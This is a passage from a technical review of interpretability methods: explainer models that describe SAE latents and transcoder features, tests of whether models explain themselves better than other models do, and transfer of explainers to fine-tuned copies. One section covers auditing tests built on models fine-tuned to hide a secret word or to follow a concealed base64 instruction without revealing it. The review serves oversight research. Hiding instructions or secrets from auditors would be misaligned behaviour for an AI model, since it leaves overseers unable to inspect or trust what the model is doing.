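The size of this effect may depend on which SAE provides the comparison. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, compared transcoder features with latents from an SAE trained on MLP inputs, so both types read the same vector. They inspected 50 random units of each type in Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and judged the two types about equally interpretable. But 50 units per type are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the two studies used different training methods and measures. Neither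 study included SAEs trained on the residual stream, which supply the training data for the vector-reading explainers discussed so far.

### When a direction and its label describe different things

Even an SAE latent's label does not exactly match its decoder direction. A transcoder feature's label and decoder direction can concern quite different concepts, because the label describes the inputs that activate the feature, while the direction is what the feature adds to the output.

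*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of such a unit. It is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but it makes the subject model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer that interpreted the written direction correctly might answer "war", and a judge comparing that answer with a label about business competition would give it a low score.

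This argument follows from the definitions and is not an experimental result. It also applies to neurons, since they too read one vector and write another. With neurons, the sign matters as well. A neuron with a negative activation writes in the direction $-d_i$, so the researcher has to insert whichever of $d_i$ and $-d_i$ matches the label. The sign-reversal examples of Meng and colleagues suggest that an explainer given the wrong sign would often get the topic right but the details wrong.

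One possible remedy is to insert the direction that the feature reads. Since the MLP's input is a normalized copy of the residual stream, researchers would first multiply each entry of $e_i$ by the normalization's learned scale for that entry to convert it to a direction in the residual stream. However, the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose the model represents cats as $(1, 0)$ and dogs as $(0.8, 0.6)$. A cat detector that does not respond to dogs must be perpendicular to the dog direction, so it points along $(0.6, -0.8)$. Its cosine similarity with the cat direction is only 0.6, and an explainer trained on decoder directions may not identify it as the cat concept.

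Encoder directions may also retain part of their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the encoder directions before and after training in a transcoder that keeps a fixed number of features active. Among features that did not match a neuron, the median cosine similarity was 0.48, so a substantial part of a typical encoder direction was still random. In another common design, where each feature has its own activation threshold, most of the working features had moved well away from their starting values.

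A better choice might be the average residual stream on tokens where the feature is active, minus the average over all tokens. This difference would represent what the activating texts have in common, so it should fit the label better than either $e_i$ or $d_i$. But researchers would have to run text through the subject model to compute it, a step that vector-reading explainers otherwise don't need.

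For a cross-layer feature, researchers must also choose among several written directions. The simplest choice is the one for the layer where the feature reads, but this may leave out most of what the feature writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the share of a feature's decoder weight that belongs to later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{m>\ell}\lVert d_i^{(m)}\rVert^2}{\sum_{m\ge\ell}\lVert d_i^{(m)}\rVert^2}$$

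In transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this share generally exceeded 0.8 for features that did not resemble neurons. Late layers also had a distinct group of neuron-like features, with a share of around 0.5. Summing all the directions would include the later ones and correspond to the feature's total contribution to the residual stream. However, directions from different layers may partly cancel, and the sum does not show at which layer each part is added.

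### Descriptions of causes and of effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much the concepts that units read and write differ. They studied SAE latents in three subject models and MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared two kinds of description. Input-side descriptions summarize a unit's exemplars. Output-side descriptions summarize the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely. One way to find these tokens is to apply the subject model's final normalization and output weights directly to the written direction:

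$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Each logit is a score for one token in the vocabulary. GPT-4o mini described the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores. A second output-side method amplified the unit while the model processed ordinary text and recorded which tokens' scores changed most.

Each description was tested in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. For the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, one with the unit amplified and two with a different random unit amplified in each. A judge then had to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

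For both SAE latents and neurons, input-side descriptions did better on the input test and output-side descriptions did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. A description can therefore be accurate about one side of a unit and miss the other. Combining the two kinds usually gave the best results on both tests.

The difference matters for SAE latents too, not just for neurons and transcoder features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-side and output-side descriptions by hand for 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP outputs:

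| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller description | 23% |
| Output side more general than input side | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

In one case, the input-side description was about political events and milestones, while the output-side description was about days, weeks and months. All the descriptions in this sample had passed the tests, so bad descriptions alone don't explain the differences.

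These results weaken the earlier contrast between unit types. An SAE trained on MLP outputs reads and writes the same space, but its exemplars still show the text that leads the MLP to produce a direction, which may not be about the concept that direction represents, so its latents could have the same mismatch as transcoder features. In the residual stream, the mismatch will vary from latent to latent, since only some directions concern the next word, as in the "New York" example.

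An experiment with inactive latents suggests that the mismatch is larger for MLP outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled latents for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, then wrote new prompts from the tokens each latent promotes and from output-side descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from MLP outputs. A token can put its own direction into the residual stream by appearing in the prompt, whereas an MLP must first compute the direction it writes. However, some of the MLP latents may have been impossible to activate with any text, and latents that never activate on ordinary text may not be typical.

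Trained explainers can overcome at least some of the mismatch in residual-stream latents. He and colleagues used the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues to compare their vector-reading explainer with Neuronpedia labels based on exemplars. Across six combinations of subject model and layer, the explainer scored an average of 16 points higher than the default labels on the input test and 8 points higher on the output test. Its average lead over the labels written by GPT-5 was 3 points on the input test and 5 on the output test.

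The explainer did better than the exemplar-based labels on the input test. It should have done worse if it only described the text a direction makes the model produce, so it had learned something about which texts go with which directions. Part of this success probably comes from its preference training on measured activations. It is unclear whether what it learned would help with a transcoder feature. The direction a residual-stream latent writes is part of the vector it reads, but for a transcoder feature, the explainer would have to infer what makes a particular MLP write the direction.

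### An unsuccessful attempt with other components

The only direct observation comes from a footnote by Li and colleagues, whose published results all use residual-stream vectors. In early experiments, they tried to explain vectors from other components of the subject model, but the explainers struggled to reproduce the reference descriptions. Li and colleagues suggest that a vector may have to enter the explainer at the same type of location it came from. Their explainers receive vectors at the token embeddings, which are part of the residual stream.

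The footnote gives no scores and doesn't name the other components or specify whether these explainers had been trained on vectors from them. If they had, the result shows that this type of explainer is hard to train on such vectors, which is a different problem from poor transfer.

The location hypothesis is more convincing for vectors of neuron activations than for the directions that neurons and transcoder features write. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector of neuron activations has 14,336 numbers, one per neuron, while the residual stream has 4,096, so the two do not share coordinates. A write direction has 4,096 numbers, and the model adds it to the residual stream, where later layers regularly process such directions. If an explainer also did poorly on write directions, the reason could be the mismatch between what a unit reads and what it writes.

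Researchers could test both explanations with existing models. The explainers of Meng and colleagues read directions from Gemma 3, and Google has released transcoders for the same model family. A researcher could give one of these explainers the directions that transcoder features write at its own layer, then run the input and output tests on its descriptions:

| Input test | Output test | Likely explanation |
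|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The explainer transfers to transcoder features |
| Poor | Good | It understands the written direction but not what activates the feature |
| Poor | Poor | It cannot interpret directions from the MLP |

The output test needs a separate baseline for each type of unit. In experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, its scores reached about 66% for residual-stream latents but only 45% to 50% for units in MLP layers, perhaps because a single MLP changes the residual stream only slightly. A low score could therefore mean that amplifying the feature has little visible effect, rather than that the description is wrong.

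An explainer trained on transcoder features would show how much of any loss is due to transfer. If it also did badly on the input test when given the direction the feature writes, that direction probably contains too little information about what activates the feature, and more training on the same input would not help much. The average difference in the residual stream on activating tokens would then be a more promising input.

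## Explainers built on a different model from the one they explain

Researchers usually build a vector-reading explainer on a copy of its subject model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, follows earlier work on activation oracles and fine-tunes a copy of the subject with LoRA. This approach requires a new explainer for every subject, each as large as the subject itself. One small backbone that explained many subjects could replace these explainers and use less compute, if its descriptions were about as good.

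Li and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. They call this the privileged access hypothesis. In philosophy of mind, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, privileged access is a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people don't have. For example, people know that they are hungry without observing their own behavior.

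The usual test for language models comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Researchers train one model on data about itself and a second model on the same data, then compare the two. If the first model does better, it may be using information about itself that the data doesn't contain.

In this section, a self-explainer is an explainer whose backbone is the subject model. The term is slightly loose, because fine-tuning changes the explainer while the subject stays fixed. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain the original model. When the task is to describe units, an explainer built on a different model gets the same vectors and labels as a self-explainer, so any advantage of one over the other must come from how easily each backbone can interpret the vectors.

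### Five backbones for one subject

Li and colleagues trained five backbones on labeled latents of Llama-3.1-8B:

- Llama-3.1-8B is the subject itself.
- Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and very similar training, but without the later training on longer texts.
- Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the subject after further training to follow instructions in a chat.
- Llama-3.1-70B had the same kind of training as the subject but has 80 layers instead of 32, and 8,192 numbers in each vector instead of 4,096.
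- Qwen3-8B is about the subject's size but has 36 layers, and Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text.

A vector from the subject doesn't fit into the 70B model, so Li and colleagues multiply it by the projection for its layer, a matrix $\Pi_\ell$ that trains together with the explainer. In one version, the projections start with random entries. In another, Li and colleagues first train them on web text to predict the explainer backbone's activation $h^{E}$ from the subject's activation $h^{M}$:

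$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\;\lVert h^{E}_{\ell,t}-\Pi_\ell\,h^{M}_{\ell,t}\rVert_2$$

The table shows how well each explainer, trained only on latents, described unseen latents and full activations.

| Backbone | Latents, judge similarity | Latents, simulator score | Full activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
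| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The subject model explains itself no better than its closest relative, Llama-3-8B, whose scores match the self-explainer's to within sampling error. The Instruct version does equally well on judge similarity but scores two to three points lower on the simulator metrics. If the subject has any advantage in explaining itself, models with very similar weights share it.

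Qwen3-8B does worse, and how much worse depends strongly on the test. Retained performance can compare backbones if $T$ is Qwen's score and $N$ is the self-explainer's:

| Test | Floor: untrained Llama-3.1-8B | Floor: nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, judge similarity | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Latents, simulator score | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Full activations, simulator score | −3.5 | −1.6 |

On latents, the Qwen explainer achieves between about half and five sixths of what training achieved for Llama. On full activations, it scores 21.1, far below both baselines, the lower of which is nearest neighbor at 38.9. On differences between activations, it scores 12.3, again below both baselines.

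One possible reason for the collapse is that the Qwen explainer learned to translate only single latents. Its training rewarded it for turning each decoder direction into the right phrase, but did not require it to map that direction to Qwen's representation of the concept. A full activation mixes many concepts. Llama's layers routinely process such mixtures because its residual stream consists of them, but Qwen's layers process mixtures of Qwen's directions, which may not help much with mixtures of Llama's.

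The 70B results fit this explanation. Pretraining the projection on full activations raised the judge similarity for latents from 63.9 to 74.1, but nearly tripled the score for full activations. However, the projection was trained on full activations only during this pretraining, so the gain on full activations may reflect that training as well as better alignment with the backbone.

### How far the 70B and Qwen scores can be trusted

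The low score of the 70B model with a random projection is weak evidence about whether a large model can explain a small one. Li and colleagues trained the 70B model only with LoRA and applied LoRA to the projections too. A low-rank update can change a matrix in only a few directions, so a projection that started random must have stayed mostly random. LoRA alone is unlikely to have caused the low score, since it worked as well as full fine-tuning for the 8B self-explainer.

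With a pretrained projection, the 70B explainer matches the self-explainer's simulator score on latents (45.2 against 45.1) and scores two points lower on judge similarity. The self-explainer still leads by 16 points on full activations. A larger model might be expected to score higher, so even a tie gives some support to the hypothesis.

It is unclear how Li and colleagues fed the vectors into Qwen3-8B. They say that it, like the 70B model, needed a projection because its vectors differ in size from the subject's. But they also list 4,096 numbers per vector for both Qwen3-8B and the subject, Llama-3.1-8B, so the vector sizes match and don't require a projection.

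A projection could still be useful because the two models' coordinates have different meanings. If Li and colleagues used one, it started from random entries, and the 70B results suggest that pretraining it could have raised Qwen's scores considerably. If they didn't, Qwen had to learn Llama's coordinates through its own weights. Either way, the comparison doesn't include a Qwen explainer with a pretrained projection, so Qwen could probably score higher than 21.1 on full activations.

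### Does similarity predict performance?

Li and colleagues argue that the more similar a backbone's activations are to the subject's, the better it explains the subject. They measure similarity in two ways. The first is the average dot product between the two models' activations on the same text:

$$s_{\text{dot}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\,\langle h^{E}_{\ell,t}(x),\,h^{M}_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle$$

They give the result as a percentage, so they presumably scaled the activations to length 1 first. The second measure uses the subject's latents. For each latent direction $v$, they compute how strongly each model's activations point along $v$ at every token of the latent's top exemplars, and then correlate the two series:

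$$s_{\text{SAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{\ell,v,x}\,\text{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{E}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\;\langle h^{M}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle\big)$$

| Backbone | Dot product | Latent pattern | Latents, judge similarity | Full activations, simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained projection | 21.5% | 54.3% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
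| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

For full activations, the four backbones rank in the same order on both measures and on the score. The relation is weak for latents, where similarity drops from nearly 100% to nearly zero but judge similarity drops by only 7 points. Li and colleagues mention the 70B model's simulator score on latents as an exception. Four backbones are also very few for a correlation, especially when three belong to one family.

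Qwen's 0.1% doesn't show that Qwen represents different concepts, because both measures mainly detect whether two models use the same coordinates, and models that started from different random weights wouldn't be expected to. For example, shuffling the order of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates and rearranging all the weights to match would give a model that produces exactly the same text as the original, but its dot-product similarity to the original would be close to zero.

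The similarity measures also depend on which layers are compared. As written, the formulas compare layers with the same number. Layer 20 is nearly two thirds of the way through the subject model but only a quarter of the way through the 70B model. This depth mismatch could lower the 70B model's measured similarity to the subject for reasons unrelated to what the 70B model represents.

Researchers could also test the hypothesis by training the shuffled copy to explain the original Llama from the original's unchanged vectors. The copy would have all of Llama's knowledge and behavior, but it would have to learn the original's coordinates, as Qwen does. If it scored about as low as Qwen, the self-explainer's advantage would come from shared coordinates. If it scored nearly as high as the ordinary self-explainer, similarity in what the models have learned would matter more.

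### A subject that is not its own best explainer

Li and colleagues also trained Llama to describe latents of Gemma 2 9B, which adds a third backbone to the scores given earlier:

| Backbone | Judge similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B (the subject) | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.5 |

The Instruct version beats the subject by almost 14 points, which contradicts the hypothesis taken literally. Li and colleagues consider the Instruct version close enough to the subject to count as a partial self, and suggest that the skills it gained from instruction tuning outweighed a slight loss of alignment. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Llama got no such benefit from instruction tuning. Perhaps the base version of Llama was already good enough at the task, or perhaps something went wrong when the base version of Gemma was trained. The standard errors are below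 one point, but they only reflect the sample of test latents, not the variation between training runs.

Meng and colleagues also found a case where a stronger backbone mattered more than a matching one. An explainer built on Gemma 3 27B, with an adapter, described the latents of Gemma 3 1B better than the explainer built on the 1B model itself.

Llama explains Gemma's latents much less well than Qwen explains Llama's. Its score of 34.5 is barely above the 33.1 of a nearest-neighbor search within the same layer, and the difference is about as large as its sampling error. Measured from the untrained Gemma's score of 24.1, Llama retains 0.54 of the Gemma self-explainer's performance and only 0.31 of the Instruct version's. The "modest loss" on latents therefore describes one pair of models, and the loss can be severe for another.

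### Swapping the subject and the explainer

Llama beat Qwen on Llama's latents, and Gemma beat Llama on Gemma's, but both results would follow if Gemma is simply the best of the three at learning to write descriptions and Qwen the worst. More test latents can't rule this out. Doing so requires two models that each explain both themselves and the other. Li and colleagues made this comparison for activation patching but not for descriptions of units.

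In activation patching, researchers replace part of a model's activations with activations from another text and record how the output changes. For example, they give the subject model "Paris is the capital of" along with several possible answers, then replace its activations at one token, in a block of eight or nine layers, with the average of the activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the text, the inserted vector, the token and the layers, and must predict whether the answer changes and what it will be. The scores below are the percentages of predictions that were right on both counts.

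| Subject | Qwen3-8B as explainer | Llama-3.1-8B as explainer | Lead of the self-explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 9.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 48.6 | 6.9 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model does. If one model were simply stronger, it would have predicted both subjects better. Differences in difficulty between the subjects don't affect this result, because each comparison is between predictions of the same subject. Llama predicts Qwen better than it predicts itself, apparently because Qwen's outcomes are easier to predict.

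A simple model of the scores makes the argument precise. Let $a_e$ be the general skill of explainer $e$, $b_s$ the ease of predicting subject $s$, and $\delta$ the bonus for explaining oneself:

$$\text{score}(e,s)=\mu+a_e+b_s+\delta\,[e=s]$$

The bracket is 1 when explainer and subject are the same model and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is a constant. The two leads are then

$$a_{\text{Qwen}}-a_{\text{Llama}}+\delta=9.9,\qquad a_{\text{Llama}}-a_{\text{Qwen}}+\delta=6.9$$

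Adding the equations gives $\delta=8.4$, and subtracting them gives Qwen an advantage of only 1.5 points in general skill. The assumption that both models get the same bonus is arbitrary, but a difference in general skill alone could not produce two positive leads.

At least half of this bonus remains, however, when the self-explainer has no access to the activation. Li and colleagues also trained each self-explainer without the inserted vector. Qwen's score fell from 64.0 to 59.9, still 5.8 points above the Llama explainer that had the vector. Llama's fell from 48.6 to 45.2, still 3.5 points above the Qwen explainer that had it.

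Self-explainers probably have an advantage here because the prompt contains the subject's input text. A self-explainer can process this text to work out the answer the subject would normally give, which is very useful because patching leaves the answer unchanged in about half of the examples. A prompt that asks for a description of an SAE latent contains no such text, so it doesn't give self-explainers this advantage. The crossed result is good evidence that models can learn to predict themselves better than other models can, but only weak evidence about descriptions of units.

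In a third task, explainers built on the subject model again did better. The subject answers multiple-choice questions that contain a hint, and the explainer predicts how the answer would change without the hint. This task involves no vectors. With Qwen as the subject, the Qwen explainer was correct in 83.4% of cases and the Llama explainer in 58.1%. With an instruction-tuned Llama as the subject, the Llama explainer scored 63.8% and the Qwen explainer 56.7%. The same-model explainers led by about 16 points on average, twice their lead in the patching task.

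### Other tests of self-prediction

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed test with the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that explainers had no advantage in explaining the model they were built on. They collected unexpected behaviors from realistic conversations and measured whether particular edits to the prompt removed them. In one case, a model misdescribed what a code function does, and the error nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the function's parameters neutral names.

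Both models were trained on 23,944 examples about each subject. Each example contained a conversation and a proposed edit, and the explainer had to predict whether the edit would change the subject's behavior. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per subject, the explainer built on the other model did as well as the one built on the subject itself, and this held for both subjects.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues' result. The effect may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues also found no advantage in a test with hints, though they had found one on other tasks. It may also need more training data to appear when the behaviors are so varied, because both models must first learn how the subject generally behaves.

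A difference in the prompts could matter too. Karvonen and colleagues show the explainer the whole conversation, including the subject's response. In the hint task of Li and colleagues, the explainer has to infer the subject's answer, which is easier for the subject itself. If much of the self-advantage comes from predicting that answer better, showing it to both explainers would remove much of the advantage.

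Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Introspective Coupling* that self-explainers do use their own computation in such tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain its earlier behavior, with a penalty that kept its behavior from changing much. The behavior still shifted slightly, so for some questions the training labels no longer matched it. In those cases, the model's explanation matched its new behavior 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

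A model that had only memorized facts about its old behavior would have favored the old labels. The effect disappeared when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty and the behavior drifted further, so the effect seems to depend on the labels staying roughly correct during training. Like the hint task, this experiment concerns what a model does with a text, not what its internal vectors mean.

### Self-knowledge or shared coordinates

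Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models explain their own internals better than other models do, but attribute this to the architecture. A model always computes in its own representation space, while any other model must first align its space with the subject's. This advantage doesn't require the model to examine its own states in any special way.

For descriptions of units, the evidence favors the view that mismatched coordinates are the main obstacle for an explainer built on a different model. The advantage of using the subject model as the explainer extends to its close relatives, which share its coordinates, and shrinks when a dissimilar backbone gets a pretrained projection. Li and colleagues also emphasize alignment, so the disagreement is mostly about whether "privileged access" is a good name for this advantage. Still, with good enough alignment,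 a different backbone should catch up if coordinates are the main obstacle, but remain behind if the subject has information about itself that no other model could obtain.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) offers a test with much more alignment training. An adapter turns one full activation of the subject into several vectors that the explainer reads like words of its prompt. The adapter first learns to make the explainer reproduce the text that led to the activation, from about 469,000 examples. The adapter and the explainer then train together on 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. For activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study compared an explainer built on the same model with one built on Qwen3-4B. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording and word order an answer shares with a reference answer:

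| Task | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as explainer | Qwen3-4B as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.286 | 0.289 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.295 | 0.265 |
| Summary of the text | 0.264 | 0.270 |
| Overall | 0.286 | 0.274 |

The Qwen explainer nearly catches up, although its backbone is only half the size of the subject. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen backbone of the subject's size scored less than half as high as the self-explainer on full activations, but it had been trained only on latents. The two studies use different measures, and answering questions about a text may be easier than giving an open-ended description of an activation. Still, the comparison suggests that much of Qwen's poor result in Li and colleagues' experiments came from how its vectors were aligned and what it was trained on. The remaining gap is in retrieving specific facts, and the smaller backbone may account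 for some of it.

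## Moving a finished explainer to a new subject model

The explainers built on a different backbone were still trained on the subject they described. Here the explainer stays fixed and the subject changes. The easiest new subject should be a fine-tuned copy of the original, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and may leave most of the model's directions unchanged.

### Fine-tuned copies of the original subject

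Karvonen and colleagues trained each activation oracle only on activations from an original model, then used it on fine-tuned copies of that model. One test uses 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to play the word game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never writes it. The researchers ran each copy on a prompt demanding the word, inserted the activations from the whole prompt into the oracle and asked the oracle for the word. The word is absent from the prompt and the copy's fine-tuning data, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text.

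In a second test, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B receives an extra instruction in base64, a simple text encoding, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle has to state the instruction. The third test, PersonaQA, uses models fine-tuned on biographies of 100 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a favorite food. The prompt contains only a person's name, and the oracle has to state that person's attributes.

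| Test | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 21% | 4% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% (best earlier interpretability method) |
| PersonaQA, three open models | about 14% | about 5% (untrained model reading the same activations) |
| PersonaQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35% | – |

The oracles also beat earlier interpretability methods on a fourth test, which asks what gender fine-tuning taught the model to assume its user is. Methods that use only text are harder to beat. The best one has the fine-tuned model continue a user message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three secret-keeping tests (Taboo, the hidden instruction and user gender).

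These results show that an oracle can read information that a model learned only through fine-tuning. They don't show how much accuracy the oracle lost by moving to the fine-tuned copy, because there is no score for an oracle trained on that copy. Some of the information may also be hard for any method to read. The PersonaQA models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the biographies correctly, but were close to chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form. On a related dataset, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, scored only 25% in an earlier study.

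Small differences in the oracle's training can greatly affect its accuracy. For one oracle trained on a narrower dataset, accuracy on user gender was 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. The oracle trained on the full dataset was much more stable, so varied training data seems to make this kind of transfer more reliable.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a control to the Taboo test. A natural language autoencoder trains an explainer to describe an activation well enough for the activation to be rebuilt from the text. The study applied such explainers, unchanged, to Taboo copies of their original subjects. Three copies of each subject received the same user message but had different secret words. The explainer named another copy's secret word at no more than 2.8% of token positions. Its correct answers are therefore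 unlikely to be lucky guesses or paraphrases of the shared message, although the copies' own replies could still contain hints.

An explainer trained on the fine-tuned copy may not be a reliable upper limit either. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained oracles on activations from either the original Qwen3-8B or one of its Taboo copies, keeping everything else the same. It reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts. If these include the secret word, an oracle trained on the original model could be better at recovering the information an auditor wants.

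All these copies were narrowly fine-tuned, and 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models was general chat. Karvonen and colleagues note that ordinary post-training changes a model in many more ways.

### Whether latents keep their meaning after fine-tuning

If researchers apply the original model's SAE to a fine-tuned copy, the decoder directions don't change, so an explainer that reads those vectors will write the same descriptions. The accuracy of those descriptions depends on whether the latents still respond to the same text.

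In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the residual-stream SAEs on the instruction-tuned version, using about 4,000 chat histories. For each SAE, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

For a large dictionary on layer 15, the replacement raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one, with the same number of active latents. The other SAEs showed no significant deterioration either, apart from those for the last layer. The two models processed different kinds of text, and the researchers think that predictions on chats are less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so the smaller increase in the instruction-tuned model doesn't mean that the SAEs suit it better.

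The result is good evidence that the directions in most layers remain usable after instruction tuning. It is weaker evidence that individual descriptions remain accurate, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if some of its latents have begun to respond to different text. Researchers could easily check this by recomputing simulator scores for descriptions that scored well on the base model, using activations from the instruction-tuned model. A large drop in score would identify latents whose meaning had changed during fine-tuning.

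### An adapter between two models

An explainer can't use a decoder direction from a separately trained model without translation. Meng and colleagues translated directions from Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B for their finished 27B explainer. They chose layer 7 of the 1B model, layer 9 of the 4B model and layer 16 of the 27B model, each about a quarter of the way through. Earlier work had found that layers at similar relative depths in different models have similar activations.

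The adapter is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

$$A(x) = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is an activation from the smaller model, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each dimension of the 27B model's vectors and one column for each dimension of the smaller model's, and $b$ is the constant vector. To fit them, the researchers ran the same web text through both models. All Gemma 3 models have the same tokenizer, so every token gives a pair of activations, $x_i$ from the smaller model and $y_i$ from the 27B model. Training minimizes the squared error

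$$\frac{1}{N d_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i+b-y_i\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch and $d_t$ the number of dimensions in the 27B model's vectors. Both models stay frozen, and the text needs no labels. The explainer's layers up to 16 are still those of the original 27B model, so the adapter's target space is exactly the one in which the explainer receives vectors.

The adapter learns from whole activations, but the explainer needs a single decoder direction. The right translation of a direction $v$ is the change it causes in the adapter's output when someone adds it to an activation $h$:

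$$A(h+v)-A(h) = (Wh+Wv+b)-(Wh+b) = Wv$$

Both $h$ and the constant $b$ cancel, so the direction has the same translation whatever else the model is representing at that token. Adding $2v$ gives $2Wv$, which points the same way.

An invented example in two dimensions shows why it would be a mistake to use $A(v)$ instead. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}5\\-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

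The adapter maps $h$ to $(11, 4)$ and $h+v$ to $(13, 5)$. The difference, $(2, 1)$, equals $Wv$. Applying the whole adapter to $v$ would give $(7, -2)$, which points in a quite different direction.

A second latent has the direction $u = (0, 1)$. Its correct translation is also $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the translation of $v$. Including the constant would turn $u$ into $(5, -2)$ and $v$ into $(7, -2)$. Their similarity would then be 0.99, so the explainer would receive almost the same direction for both latents.

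The explainer then receives $Wv$ through the usual insertion formula. As with an adapter between layers, the formula scales a direction back up even if $W$ has shrunk it almost to nothing, and it scales up any errors too.

Rare concepts are particularly likely to be translated inaccurately. The researchers used the 1B adapter after 3,000 training steps, when it had seen about 25 million pairs (8,192 per step). A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 would have appeared in about 2,500 of them. It would contribute very little to the total error, so training would do little to improve the translation of its direction unless the same matrix entries also help with common concepts.

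### Results for Gemma 3 1B and 4B

The adapter is compared with native explainers, which Meng and colleagues built on the 1B and 4B models themselves and trained on 24,000 labeled latents each. The ratio is the adapter's score divided by the native score, without subtracting a floor, because the floor for reference agreement is close to zero here.

| Subject | Test set | Native explainer | Adapter and 27B explainer | Ratio |
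|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | Global Train-Standard | 17.6% | 18.2% | 1.03 |
| | Low-Index Gold | 35.5% | 39.0% | 1.10 |
| | Global Gold | 14.7% | 17.4% | 1.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | Global Train-Standard | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.87 |
| | Low-Index Gold | 56.0% | 49.0% | 0.88 |
| | Global Gold | 39.4% | 32.1% | 0.81 |

The transferred explainer kept 81% to 88% of the native score for the 4B model and slightly exceeded it for the 1B model. All six scores are far above the untrained floor, so the adapter carries over a good deal of meaning between models.

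The adapter's lead on the 1B model is less secure than it looks in the table. Sampling error is up to about 2 points for the two large test sets and 5 points for Low-Index Gold, so none of the three gains is clearly real. On Global Train-Standard, a native explainer trained on only 12,000 latents scored 19.6%, above the adapter's 18.2%. The losses on the 4B model's two large test sets are more than twice their sampling error.

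The Low-Index Gold scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Meng and colleagues scored the adapter on this test set's 200 latents every 1,000 steps and kept the version that did best. They did not use the other two sets to choose the version. The procedure therefore used 200 labels from the new subject, although the adapter's training used none. Choosing the version with the lowest error on held-out activations would have avoided labels altogether.

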